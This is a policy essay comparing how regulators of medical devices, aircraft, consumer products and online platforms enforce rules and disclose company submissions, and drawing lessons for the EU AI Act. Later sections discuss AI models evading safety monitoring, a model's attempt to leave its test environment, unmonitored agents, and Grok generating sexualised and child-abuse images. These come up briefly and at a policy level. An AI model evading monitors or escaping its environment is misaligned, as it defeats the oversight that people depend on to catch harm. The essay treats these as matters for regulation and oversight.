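| | First step | Reason to escalate | Harshest sanction | Length of one case |
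|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US medical devices** | Written observations after an inspection | Poor reply, or serious risk to patients | Court order to stop production; prosecution | Philips: 34 months from recall to court order |
| **US aviation** | Advice, training or an agreed correction | Reckless, deliberate or repeated breach; refusal to fix it | Loss of certificate; prosecution | Boeing: production cap within three weeks, proposed fine after 20 months |
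| **EU product safety** | Request for test reports, or a voluntary fix | Company does not correct the problem; serious risk | Ban and recall; national fines | iPhone 12: six weeks from sales ban to fix |
| **EU online platforms** | Request for information | Suspected breach | Fine of up to 6% of turnover; temporary blocking by a court | AliExpress: 28 months from opening to fine |

### Medical devices and the Philips recall

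The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects medical device factories. If inspectors find problems, they give the company a written list of observations at the end of the visit. The list is not a formal finding that the company broke the law, and the company normally has 15 working days to reply. If the reply is unconvincing or the problem is serious, the FDA can send a warning letter. It publishes these letters, so customers and investors hear of the problem.

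Companies usually recall dangerous devices themselves. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, but it rarely has to. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction to stop a company from making or selling its devices. Many companies prefer to negotiate a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order.

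In June 2021 Philips, a Dutch health technology company, recalled ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea. The foam that dampened their noise could break down, and patients might inhale the particles or gases. According to the FDA, the recall affected 15 million devices worldwide.

FDA inspectors then went to the factory in Murrysville, Pennsylvania. They found 14 tests or assessments in the company's files that had raised concerns about the foam, the oldest from 2016. In March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to do more to notify patients, many of whom still had not heard of the recall. According to Philips, talks about a consent decree began that July. The company announced an agreement on the terms 18 months later, in January 2024.

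A federal court entered the decree on 9 April 2024. The court ordered Philips to stop making most of its sleep and respiratory devices at three Pennsylvania sites until the company took specific steps to make them safer, according to Medtrade's *The Philips Respironics Consent Decree* (2024). The FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics* adds that the decree names the chief executive, Roy Jakobs, as a defendant. Later that month, Philips agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle injury claims in the United States.

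The decree put the burden of proof on Philips, which could not resume normal production until it had met the conditions. The FDA therefore did not have to prove that each new machine was dangerous. But the decree came almost three years after the recall, so it did little for people who had been using machines with the old foam.

The inspection mattered at least as much as the sanctions. A written question about the foam might have produced a careful answer from the company's lawyers, whereas inspectors in the factory could read the old test reports themselves. The AI Office has no express power to enter the premises of a model provider.

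### Aircraft and the limits of leniency

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers correction to punishment. Under a policy it adopted in 2015, its staff should first try education, counselling and corrective measures if these can solve the problem, according to *FAA Compliance Action* by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022) continues the policy.

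The FAA distinguishes between compliance, administrative and legal enforcement action. A compliance action is an agreed correction, such as retraining a mechanic or rewriting a procedure. An administrative action is a warning notice or a letter recording what the company will correct. Legal action can mean a fine or the loss of the certificate a company needs to operate. According to *FAA Enforcement Process* by ARSA, a trade association of aircraft repair companies, the FAA can also refer a case to the Department of Justice for prosecution. FAA staff should skip the milder steps if someone broke the rules deliberately or recklessly, or refuses to correct the problem.

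A company that reports its own breach to the FAA can usually avoid a fine. It must report promptly, before the agency finds out another way. The breach must have been unintentional, and the company must stop it at once and agree on a lasting fix. The AI Act offers model providers no such leniency, but the Commission could write these conditions into guidelines on fines to reward candour without excusing deliberate breaches.

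Such a promise only works if companies can rely on it. The FAA has not applied its cooperative approach uniformly, according to National Law Review's *Federal Aviation Administration Order 2150.3C*. The AI Office should find it easier to be consistent, because it is a single office supervising a few dozen companies.

Boeing's production of the 737 shows what can go wrong when a company keeps promising to improve. In December 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle several FAA cases and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it failed to improve its compliance over the next five years. A suspended fine like this is a sensible step between a warning and full punishment. In 2021, however, the FAA collected only $5.4 million of the $24 million, even though Boeing had missed some of its targets.

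On 5 January 2024, a panel that plugged an unused door opening blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place, and Boeing had no record of the removal.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after the accident. Within three weeks, it announced that it would not let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX, which in effect capped output at 38 a month. Much later, in September 2025, it proposed a $3.1 million fine for hundreds of quality violations, some connected with the accident. The fine mattered much less than the restrictions, since it was a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, but the FAA said it had used its maximum authority. It raised the production cap to 42 a month in October 2025.

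In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, partly blamed the FAA. It concluded that the agency's surveillance and audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated, systemic problems with the way it removed parts. This is a stronger argument against how the FAA escalated than against starting with leniency. Correction suits a company that makes an honest mistake and then stops making it. Boeing kept repeating its mistakes, and the FAA should have treated that as a reason to escalate.

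The FAA also authorises some Boeing employees to carry out checks on its behalf. The proposed fine covered an incident in which another employee pressed one of these checkers to approve an aircraft that the checker thought did not meet the standards. AI providers evaluate their own models under the AI Act, often shortly before a planned release, so their safety staff could easily come under similar pressure.

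### Ordinary product safety in the EU

Much of the AI Act's enforcement vocabulary, including withdrawal and recall, comes from EU product safety law. The Market Surveillance Regulation gives national authorities powers over products that have specific EU rules, such as toys and phones. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers other consumer products and fills gaps in those rules.

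An authority often begins by asking for test reports or a voluntary fix. Once it concludes that a product is dangerous or breaks the rules, it must require proportionate corrective action without delay, such as a warning label or a safer component. This duty is stricter than Article 93 of the AI Act, under which the Commission "may" request measures from a model provider. If the company does nothing or its fix fails, the authority must ensure that the product is restricted, banned or recalled.

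For a serious risk, the authority can go straight to a recall if nothing else would remove the danger. It must also alert the rest of the EU through the Safety Gate system, which carried more than 4,100 alerts in 2024. Fines vary by country. The Commission proposed that the maximum fine for breaching the General Product Safety Regulation be at least 4% of turnover, but lawmakers dropped the idea.

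On 12 September 2023, the French radio frequency agency, ANFR, ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 in France. The agency had found that the body absorbs 5.74 watts of radio energy per kilogram when someone holds the phone or carries it in a pocket, which is above the EU limit of 4. Apple also had to fix or recall the phones that customers already owned. It disputed the result and blamed the French test method, but wrote a software update, which the agency checked. Apple released the update in late October, about six weeks after the ban.

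The case went quickly because the agency could compare one measurement with one legal limit. The ban also cost Apple sales from the first day, and Apple could fix millions of phones remotely. But the iPhone 12 had been on sale for almost three years before the ban. Manufacturers of most products in the EU declare their own compliance, and the authorities check a sample afterwards.

### The Commission's record with online platforms

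The Digital Services Act (DSA) is probably the best guide to how the Commission will treat AI providers. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, and the same commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both the DSA and the AI Act.

The Commission usually starts with requests for information, and opens formal proceedings if it suspects a breach. It can accept binding commitments, or send preliminary findings and then impose a fine. If a breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, it can have a national authority ask a judge to block the service temporarily. The main cases so far have taken very different amounts of time:

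| Case | Opened | Outcome | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TikTok Lite** | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| **Temu** | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| **X, transparency** | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| **AliExpress** | March 2024 | Binding commitments on most issues, June 2025; €550 million fine on the rest, July 2026 | 28 months |
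| **Meta, scam advertisements** | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months so far |
| **X, Grok** | January 2026 | Open | 10 months so far |

The TikTok Lite app rewarded people for watching videos. When the Commission opened the case, it threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them itself two days later and then promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently. A credible threat was enough because it targeted a single feature that the company could do without.

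In the AliExpress case, the Commission accepted commitments on the issues where the company was willing to change and continued to pursue the other two. According to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026), the settled issues included advertising transparency and the handling of reports about illegal products. The Commission would find it harder to combine settlement and continued enforcement in this way with an AI model provider, because it can make a provider's commitments binding only if they concern systemic risk.

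Cooperation can also affect which companies are fined. The French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) welcomed the fine on X and also mentioned TikTok's binding commitments on its advertising repository, a public database of the advertisements on a platform. X was fined partly because its own repository was inadequate. Another reason was its blue checkmark, which anyone could buy and which the Commission considered misleading (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

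The Commission bases DSA fines on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. When it fined AliExpress, it also counted the novelty of the law in the company's favour, according to PPC Land, and the fine was below the 6% ceiling. AliExpress still called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026). The first AI provider to face a fine can argue that its law is even newer. That argument should carry little weight if the provider hid a test result, because providers don't need years of case law to know that this is wrong.

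Politics may have slowed at least one case, the Commission's case against X. The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk’s X €120m for transparency violations* (2025) reported that observers had expected a decision before the summer and widely saw the delay as an attempt to avoid trouble in trade talks with the United States. The Commission said it wanted to get the case legally and technically right. Most leading AI providers are American, so people will suspect the same motive if their cases are delayed, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

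A fine does not end the problem either. The Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, seven months after the fine, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Commission accepted Temu's plan on 26 October, and The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. That deadline falls about 28 months after the Commission opened the case.

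### Grok and the speed of harm

The Grok inquiry comes closest to AI supervision. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Research cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* found that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images showed the sexual abuse of children.

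On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to find out whether X had properly assessed and reduced these risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also lists a duty to send the Commission a special risk assessment before adding a feature that critically changes a platform's risks. The DSA therefore requires the company to assess such a feature before release, but not to get permission to release it.

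X had filed three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is part of X's service or closely related to it, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, it should say so in general terms, because an AI provider could also leave a risky product out of its assessment.

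Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. That doubt is reasonable, since the inquiry was still open after ten months. But a clear ban is easier to enforce than a duty to assess risks, because the Commission only has to show what the system does.

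### What carries over to AI models

Companies in all of these industries deal with their regulators repeatedly, as AI providers will. This gives companies a reason to behave well, but the reason is weaker for AI providers. Philips needs the FDA's permission to sell many of its new devices, and Boeing cannot deliver a 737 without an airworthiness certificate. An AI provider deals with the AI Office each time it has a new model, but doesn't need the office's permission to release the model.

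Each of these regulators also depends on what companies know and write down, and each has encountered gaps in that information. Philips had old test reports that the FDA had not seen, Boeing had failed to record the work on the panel, and X left Grok out of its reports. Even a complete risk assessment is of limited use if nobody acts on it. Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, but according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual reports.

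Regulators usually turned to independent evidence. In the Temu case, an independent testing organisation bought products on the platform for the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Officials could use that result to show that Temu had underestimated the risk, without having to argue about the wording of its report. The AI Office can gather similar evidence by evaluating models itself.

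### What does not carry over

A charger either passes or fails a safety test, and the iPhone 12 exceeded a legal limit, but AI has no agreed safety test and no set limit on hacking ability. If the Commission orders a provider to make a model safer, the provider can dispute both the test and the limit. The DSA cases suggest a way around this. The Commission fined Temu for assessing its risks badly, which it could prove without deciding how many dangerous toys a marketplace may tolerate. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes a similar duty to assess risks, so the first fines for models with systemic risk may well concern poor assessments.

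Recalls also work differently for AI models. Philips needed years to repair or replace its machines. An AI provider can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot retrieve weights it has published, a problem that doesn't arise with the physical products in these cases. Even a successful recall can do harm. Guidance published by AARC, an American association for respiratory care, warned that some patients might be better off continuing to use a recalled device because replacements were scarce. Hospitals and businesses that have built their software on a withdrawn model could face a similar choice.

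The speed of AI development is both an advantage and a problem for the regulator. A provider can correct a model within weeks, much as Apple corrected the iPhone. But a case that takes as long as Temu's or AliExpress's will probably outlast several generations of the model, making an order to fix the original version pointless. The FAA avoided this problem by capping the factory's output instead of dealing only with the aircraft that lost its panel. For AI, the equivalent is an order or commitment that covers how a provider tests and secures all its advanced models.

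The most important difference is that AI models don't need approval before release. The FDA reviews many higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale, and the FAA certifies each aircraft design. Approval doesn't guarantee safety, since the Philips machines and the 737 MAX had both passed these checks. But it lets a regulator delay a release, which is much easier than removing a product people already use. The AI Act only requires a provider to notify the Commission that a model has reached the threshold for systemic risk.

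The Commission can make up for some of this by using conditions as the FDA and the FAA did. If an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, the Commission could restrict its availability until the provider passes an agreed test. It could also accept a binding commitment from the provider to have independent experts check the safeguards before it offers the model to more customers. Such a condition would take effect immediately and give the provider a much stronger reason to act quickly than a fine after two years would.

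## How much of what companies submit should the public see?

Regulators of medicines, chemicals and aircraft all collect safety information from companies, but the rules on who else may read it differ widely. The EU publishes most of what drug makers report about their trials. American law lets chemical companies keep information secret if they can justify it, usually for ten years at a time. It also stops the aviation regulator from releasing much of what airlines submit voluntarily. AI regulation has no settled practice yet.

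### The case for secrecy

A company that expects its answers to a regulator to stay private has less reason to let lawyers polish them. An engineer who knows that journalists, competitors and claimants' lawyers will read an answer may write "performance varied" instead of "the monitor missed it". This argument for confidentiality is strongest for information the company could have withheld, such as a remark in a technical compliance dialogue. It is weaker for documents the company has to submit, although the company can still word those more vaguely.

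Secrecy also stops rivals from copying a provider's research. If one provider spends €50 million finding out which training methods fail, a competitor that reads the results saves most of that money, and other providers may then be less willing to fund such research. But when the secret is a better way to contain a dangerous model, the public benefits if other providers copy it.

Publishing a description of how testers got around a model's safeguards gives attackers instructions they can use until the provider fixes the weakness. The harm from disclosing this kind of information falls on the public as well as the company.

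### The case for openness

Outsiders catch errors that a regulator misses, because no agency employs every expert who might notice a bad test or a wrong calculation. Outsiders can also notice when a regulator has become too friendly with its industry, which is hard if they can't see the evidence or the decisions.

The other argument for openness is that people who never agreed to a risk have a moral claim to know how large it is and how sure anyone can be about it. That claim covers conclusions and the main evidence for them, but rarely source code.

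The case for disclosure and the case for confidentiality are mostly about different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Outsiders learn a lot from a test result, and rivals usually learn little. A training recipe is useful to rivals, but the public can learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous a model is.

### Medicines: the EU publishes the trials

Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports in a company's application once the Commission has decided on the medicine. Companies may propose redactions but must justify them. According to the agency's report on its first year of publishing, it released about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines and accepted roughly a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds. About 130 pages, or 0.01% of the total, contained such a redaction.

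Two companies went to court to stop the agency from releasing documents on request. PTC Therapeutics wanted to protect a trial report on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health wanted to protect toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both argued that such reports are confidential as a class. In January 2020 the Court of Justice rejected this argument, against the advice of its Advocate General. It held that an agency may presume that certain kinds of documents are confidential, but does not have to. A company that wants a passage withheld must explain specifically how its release would cause harm, and a hypothetical risk is not enough.

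Drug makers have kept applying for approval in Europe, so publication has not visibly deterred them. This is only modest evidence for publishing AI companies' secrets, because drug makers have other protection. They hold patents, and for eight years a competitor cannot use their trial data to get its own version approved in the EU. A rival AI company that learns a training method can use it immediately, on servers nobody else can inspect. Drug makers must also submit their trial data before they can sell a medicine, so publication does little to reduce what the agency receives.

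The best evidence that outsiders catch errors comes from the flu drug Tamiflu. Governments stockpiled it partly because an analysis of ten company trials, most of them unpublished, had reported fewer complications and hospital admissions. The British government alone spent £424 million. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years obtaining the full trial reports, some of them from the EMA's own files. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. A later analysis, funded by the manufacturer, found fewer admissions. Access to the reports let both sides argue from the evidence, though it did not end the dispute.

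Publication takes staff, though. The EMA suspended it for most medicines from the end of 2018 until September 2023, after Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam. The AI Office is already short of staff and could easily have to do the same.

### Chemicals: secrets that expire

A 2005 audit by the US Government Accountability Office examined secrecy claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act. About 95% of companies' notices of new chemicals contained information they claimed was confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) challenged only about 14 claims a year because each challenge took so much work. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. The EPA presumably picked the weakest ones, but many companies still seem to have claimed secrecy out of habit.

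Since Congress changed the law in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. The EPA has 90 days to review nearly every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and it must also review at least 25% of other claims. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, and the first claims made under the new rules reached that limit in June 2026. Some claims, including those covering details of manufacturing processes and sales, need no justification and do not expire.

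Random checks are an efficient way to discourage careless confidentiality claims. If a company makes 20 unjustified claims and the regulator has a 25% chance of reviewing each one, the chance that it reviews none of them is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The AI Office could check providers' proposed redactions in the same way, without reading every page, but its staff would still need the expertise to recognise an unjustified one.

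The American law also generally denies confidentiality to health and safety studies, although a company may black out the parts that would reveal how it makes a chemical. Separating safety evidence from sensitive methods in this way would be useful for AI, but it is harder to do. If evaluators get a model to explain how to make a toxin, their account of how they did it is safety evidence, but it also shows readers how to get the same explanation.

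Chemical plants offer a precedent for disclosing information that attackers could use. In the late 1990s, the EPA planned to put companies' worst-case accident scenarios online, and security officials objected that terrorists could use them to choose targets. In 1999, Congress settled on reading rooms, where residents can read the scenarios and take notes but cannot make copies. Nobody knows whether this has prevented an attack, but people living near a plant can still find out how an accident might affect them.

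### Aviation: confidentiality in exchange for reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA then invited pilots to report such mistakes. Many did not want to report them to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing or publishing anything, and has received more than two million reports. In 1996, Congress passed a separate law for information that companies and individuals volunteer to the FAA itself. The FAA may not disclose this information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it and that the information helps the agency do its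 job.

Aviation is the strongest support for the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. But pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA can also usually avoid a penalty, so the number of reports does not show how much of the reporting is due to confidentiality and how much to leniency.

Confidential reports also help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later reviewed FAA data and voluntary reports from 2011 to 2024. It found that helicopters near the airport had set off a collision alarm in an airliner's cockpit at least once a month, a pattern the FAA had not acted on.

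Aviation is more open after an accident, because the Safety Board publishes the factual evidence from its investigations. The same division could work for AI. A provider could confidentially report a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment, while the public would get a full account of an event like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Can anyone ask for the AI Office's files?

Under Regulation 1049/2001, anyone who lives in the EU can ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one that a company submitted, and does not have to give a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

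The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. When it is unclear whether a company's document is sensitive, the Commission must consult the company, but the company cannot veto disclosure.

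Normally, the Commission must examine each document and explain what harm its release would do. As an exception, the Court of Justice lets the Commission presume that some investigation files are closed as a whole. The Court accepted this for state aid in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010) and for cartels in *EnBW* (2014), in which an energy company wanted evidence for a damages claim. If the public could read a whole file, the limits on what the parties may see would be pointless. An applicant can still show that the presumption does not cover a particular document or that the public interest outweighs it, but a general appeal to transparency rarely succeeds.

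No court is known to have applied this presumption to the AI Act, but one very probably will, because the Implementing Regulation also limits what an accused provider can read. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI, a journalist who asks for the company's replies to the November questions can expect a refusal. The presumption may continue to apply after the case ends, since old replies can still contain commercial secrets.

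Suppose the same journalist instead asks for the copyright policy of a provider that is not under investigation. The Commission would probably have to review the policy passage by passage, as the EMA did with PTC's report, because it could not simply declare the whole file closed to the public. Article 78's duty of confidentiality would influence the result, but EU courts try to apply such rules together with the right of access.

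### Must the Commission publish its decisions?

For AI systems, Article 75d(4), which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on binding commitments, non-compliance and penalties. The Office must name the parties and state the main content of each decision, while protecting confidential information. The duty covers every decision under Articles 75b and 75c, including decisions to close a case because the Office found no breach, so the public record will show when a company has been cleared. The duty does not cover the decision to start an investigation.

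The Act does not require the Commission to publish its decisions against model providers, in Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101, and the 2026 amendments did not add such a duty. The AI Office must publish its decision when it fines a company because its chatbot fails to identify itself as a machine, but the Commission does not have to when it fines the same company for skipping safety tests on the underlying model. The only information about models that the Commission must publish is a list of those with systemic risk.

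The Commission may still publish its decisions voluntarily. In *Bank Austria*, the General Court held that EU institutions may normally publish what they adopt unless a rule such as professional secrecy prevents it. The Commission also has good reason to publish, because other providers need to know what counts as a breach, and a published penalty can make them more careful, as the study of American press releases on workplace safety found. But if publication is voluntary, the Commission can announce its successes quickly and delay or withhold embarrassing settlements, so lawmakers should extend Article 75d(4) to models.

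### What the Code of Practice makes public

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter write two main documents: a framework that explains how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a model report that sets out the risks and safeguards of one model. The AI Office gets both without redactions, while the public gets only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

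The transparency chapter only encourages companies to consider publishing parts of their technical documentation, and the copyright chapter only encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy. The Code does not require companies to publish their serious incident reports either.

Unlike redacted trial reports, where readers can see the black bars and complain about them, the safety summaries do not show where material was left out. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company omitted a trade secret or a bad result.

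### What METR saw and the public did not

In August 2026 Anthropic completed its *Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. The company published a redacted version and gave the internal version to METR, an evaluation group.

METR published its assessment of one part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were less confident in the safeguards. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

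The redactions may have been entirely reasonable, because an example of behaviour that the monitoring missed could teach an attacker, or a future model trained on the text, how to avoid detection. But they still misled the public in Anthropic's favour, even if the company was not trying to look good. Readers have to trust METR on this, because they cannot see the examples. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions to it.

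The next dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, although it agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

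METR also carried out its own study at Anthropic from August to October. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmark scores alone are consistent with anything from almost no speedup (1.1 times) to nearly a tripling (2.9 times), depending on the analysis. METR's judgement therefore rests partly on other evidence, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

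Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. If faster development is itself dangerous, the public also has an interest in keeping them secret, which makes this the strongest form of the argument about rivals. But secrecy also benefits the company commercially, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial advantage motivated a particular redaction.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

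Byrne has the better argument. The risk that rivals might read the study is a reason not to publish it, but it is not by itself a reason to withhold it from a committee that promises confidentiality. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let committee members read the study in a secure room. In the EU, the Commission could use Article 91 to demand the parts it needed.

### Between publication and secrecy

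Redacted reports are the obvious compromise, but the Anthropic case shows that someone who has read the full text needs to check them. California already requires developers to explain their redactions. A stronger rule would have that reader confirm that the published version supports the same conclusions. METR did something close to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It told readers that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions, which is more than they could learn from the redactions alone.

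A redacted report can still disclose embarrassing facts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists problems from Anthropic's August report, such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The argument that publicity destroys candour is therefore at best incomplete.

Delayed release suits information that loses its value over time. The ten years used in the American chemicals law would be far too long for AI, where a training method may be out of date in two. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar rule could apply to weaknesses in safeguards, with extensions if newer models share them. But delay is useless for warnings. Brinsa points out that if AI speeds up the development of its successors, oversight has to happen between an internal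 advance and its disclosure.

Aggregate statistics can reveal a trend without exposing a company. The AI Office could publish how many serious incidents providers reported, how many involved a model leaving its test environment and how long the reports took. But there are few providers, and if only two report incidents, each can subtract its own number from the total to learn the other's. With five or more, this is no longer a problem unless most of them share their numbers with each other. The AI Office could also publish figures on its own work, such as how many requests it sent and how many replies arrived late, which would expose no company's secrets.

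Independent reviewers with full access can check information that the public can't see. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). But the company decides who gets access. During METR's study of research speed, Bot Mutiny reports, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing all of this, which a less scrupulous reviewer might not do.

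A regulator could remove much of the conflict by choosing the reviewers itself, as the Commission can when it appoints experts to evaluate a model. Gauci suggests using a levy on the industry to fund secure facilities where experts could examine algorithms confidentially. Reviewers would then not depend on the goodwill of the company they review.

Even independent reviewers cannot replace public evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Investors accept an auditor's short opinion on a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to count money. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement, and they will not reach one if a few companies keep the best evidence private.

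The right mixture depends on what a document contains. For a provider's risk assessment, the arguments above point to something like this:

| Information | Who should see it, and when |
|---|---|
| **Overall level of risk, and how certain the company is** | The public, at release |
| **Test results** | The public, at release, as ranges if exact scores would help rivals |
| **Failures of monitoring** | Reviewers and the AI Office at once; the public gets the number and seriousness, without the method |
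| **Ways around the safeguards** | Reviewers and the AI Office at once; the public only after a fix |
| **Training methods** | The AI Office if it needs them; the public after a few years, or never |

Monitoring failures are the hardest information to classify as public or confidential, because the public most needs them to judge a company's assurances, but the details may help somebody defeat the monitoring. A published count would not tell researchers why the monitoring failed. But if Anthropic's public report had included a fair count of the examples it withheld, readers could have seen for themselves that the monitoring was weaker than it looked.
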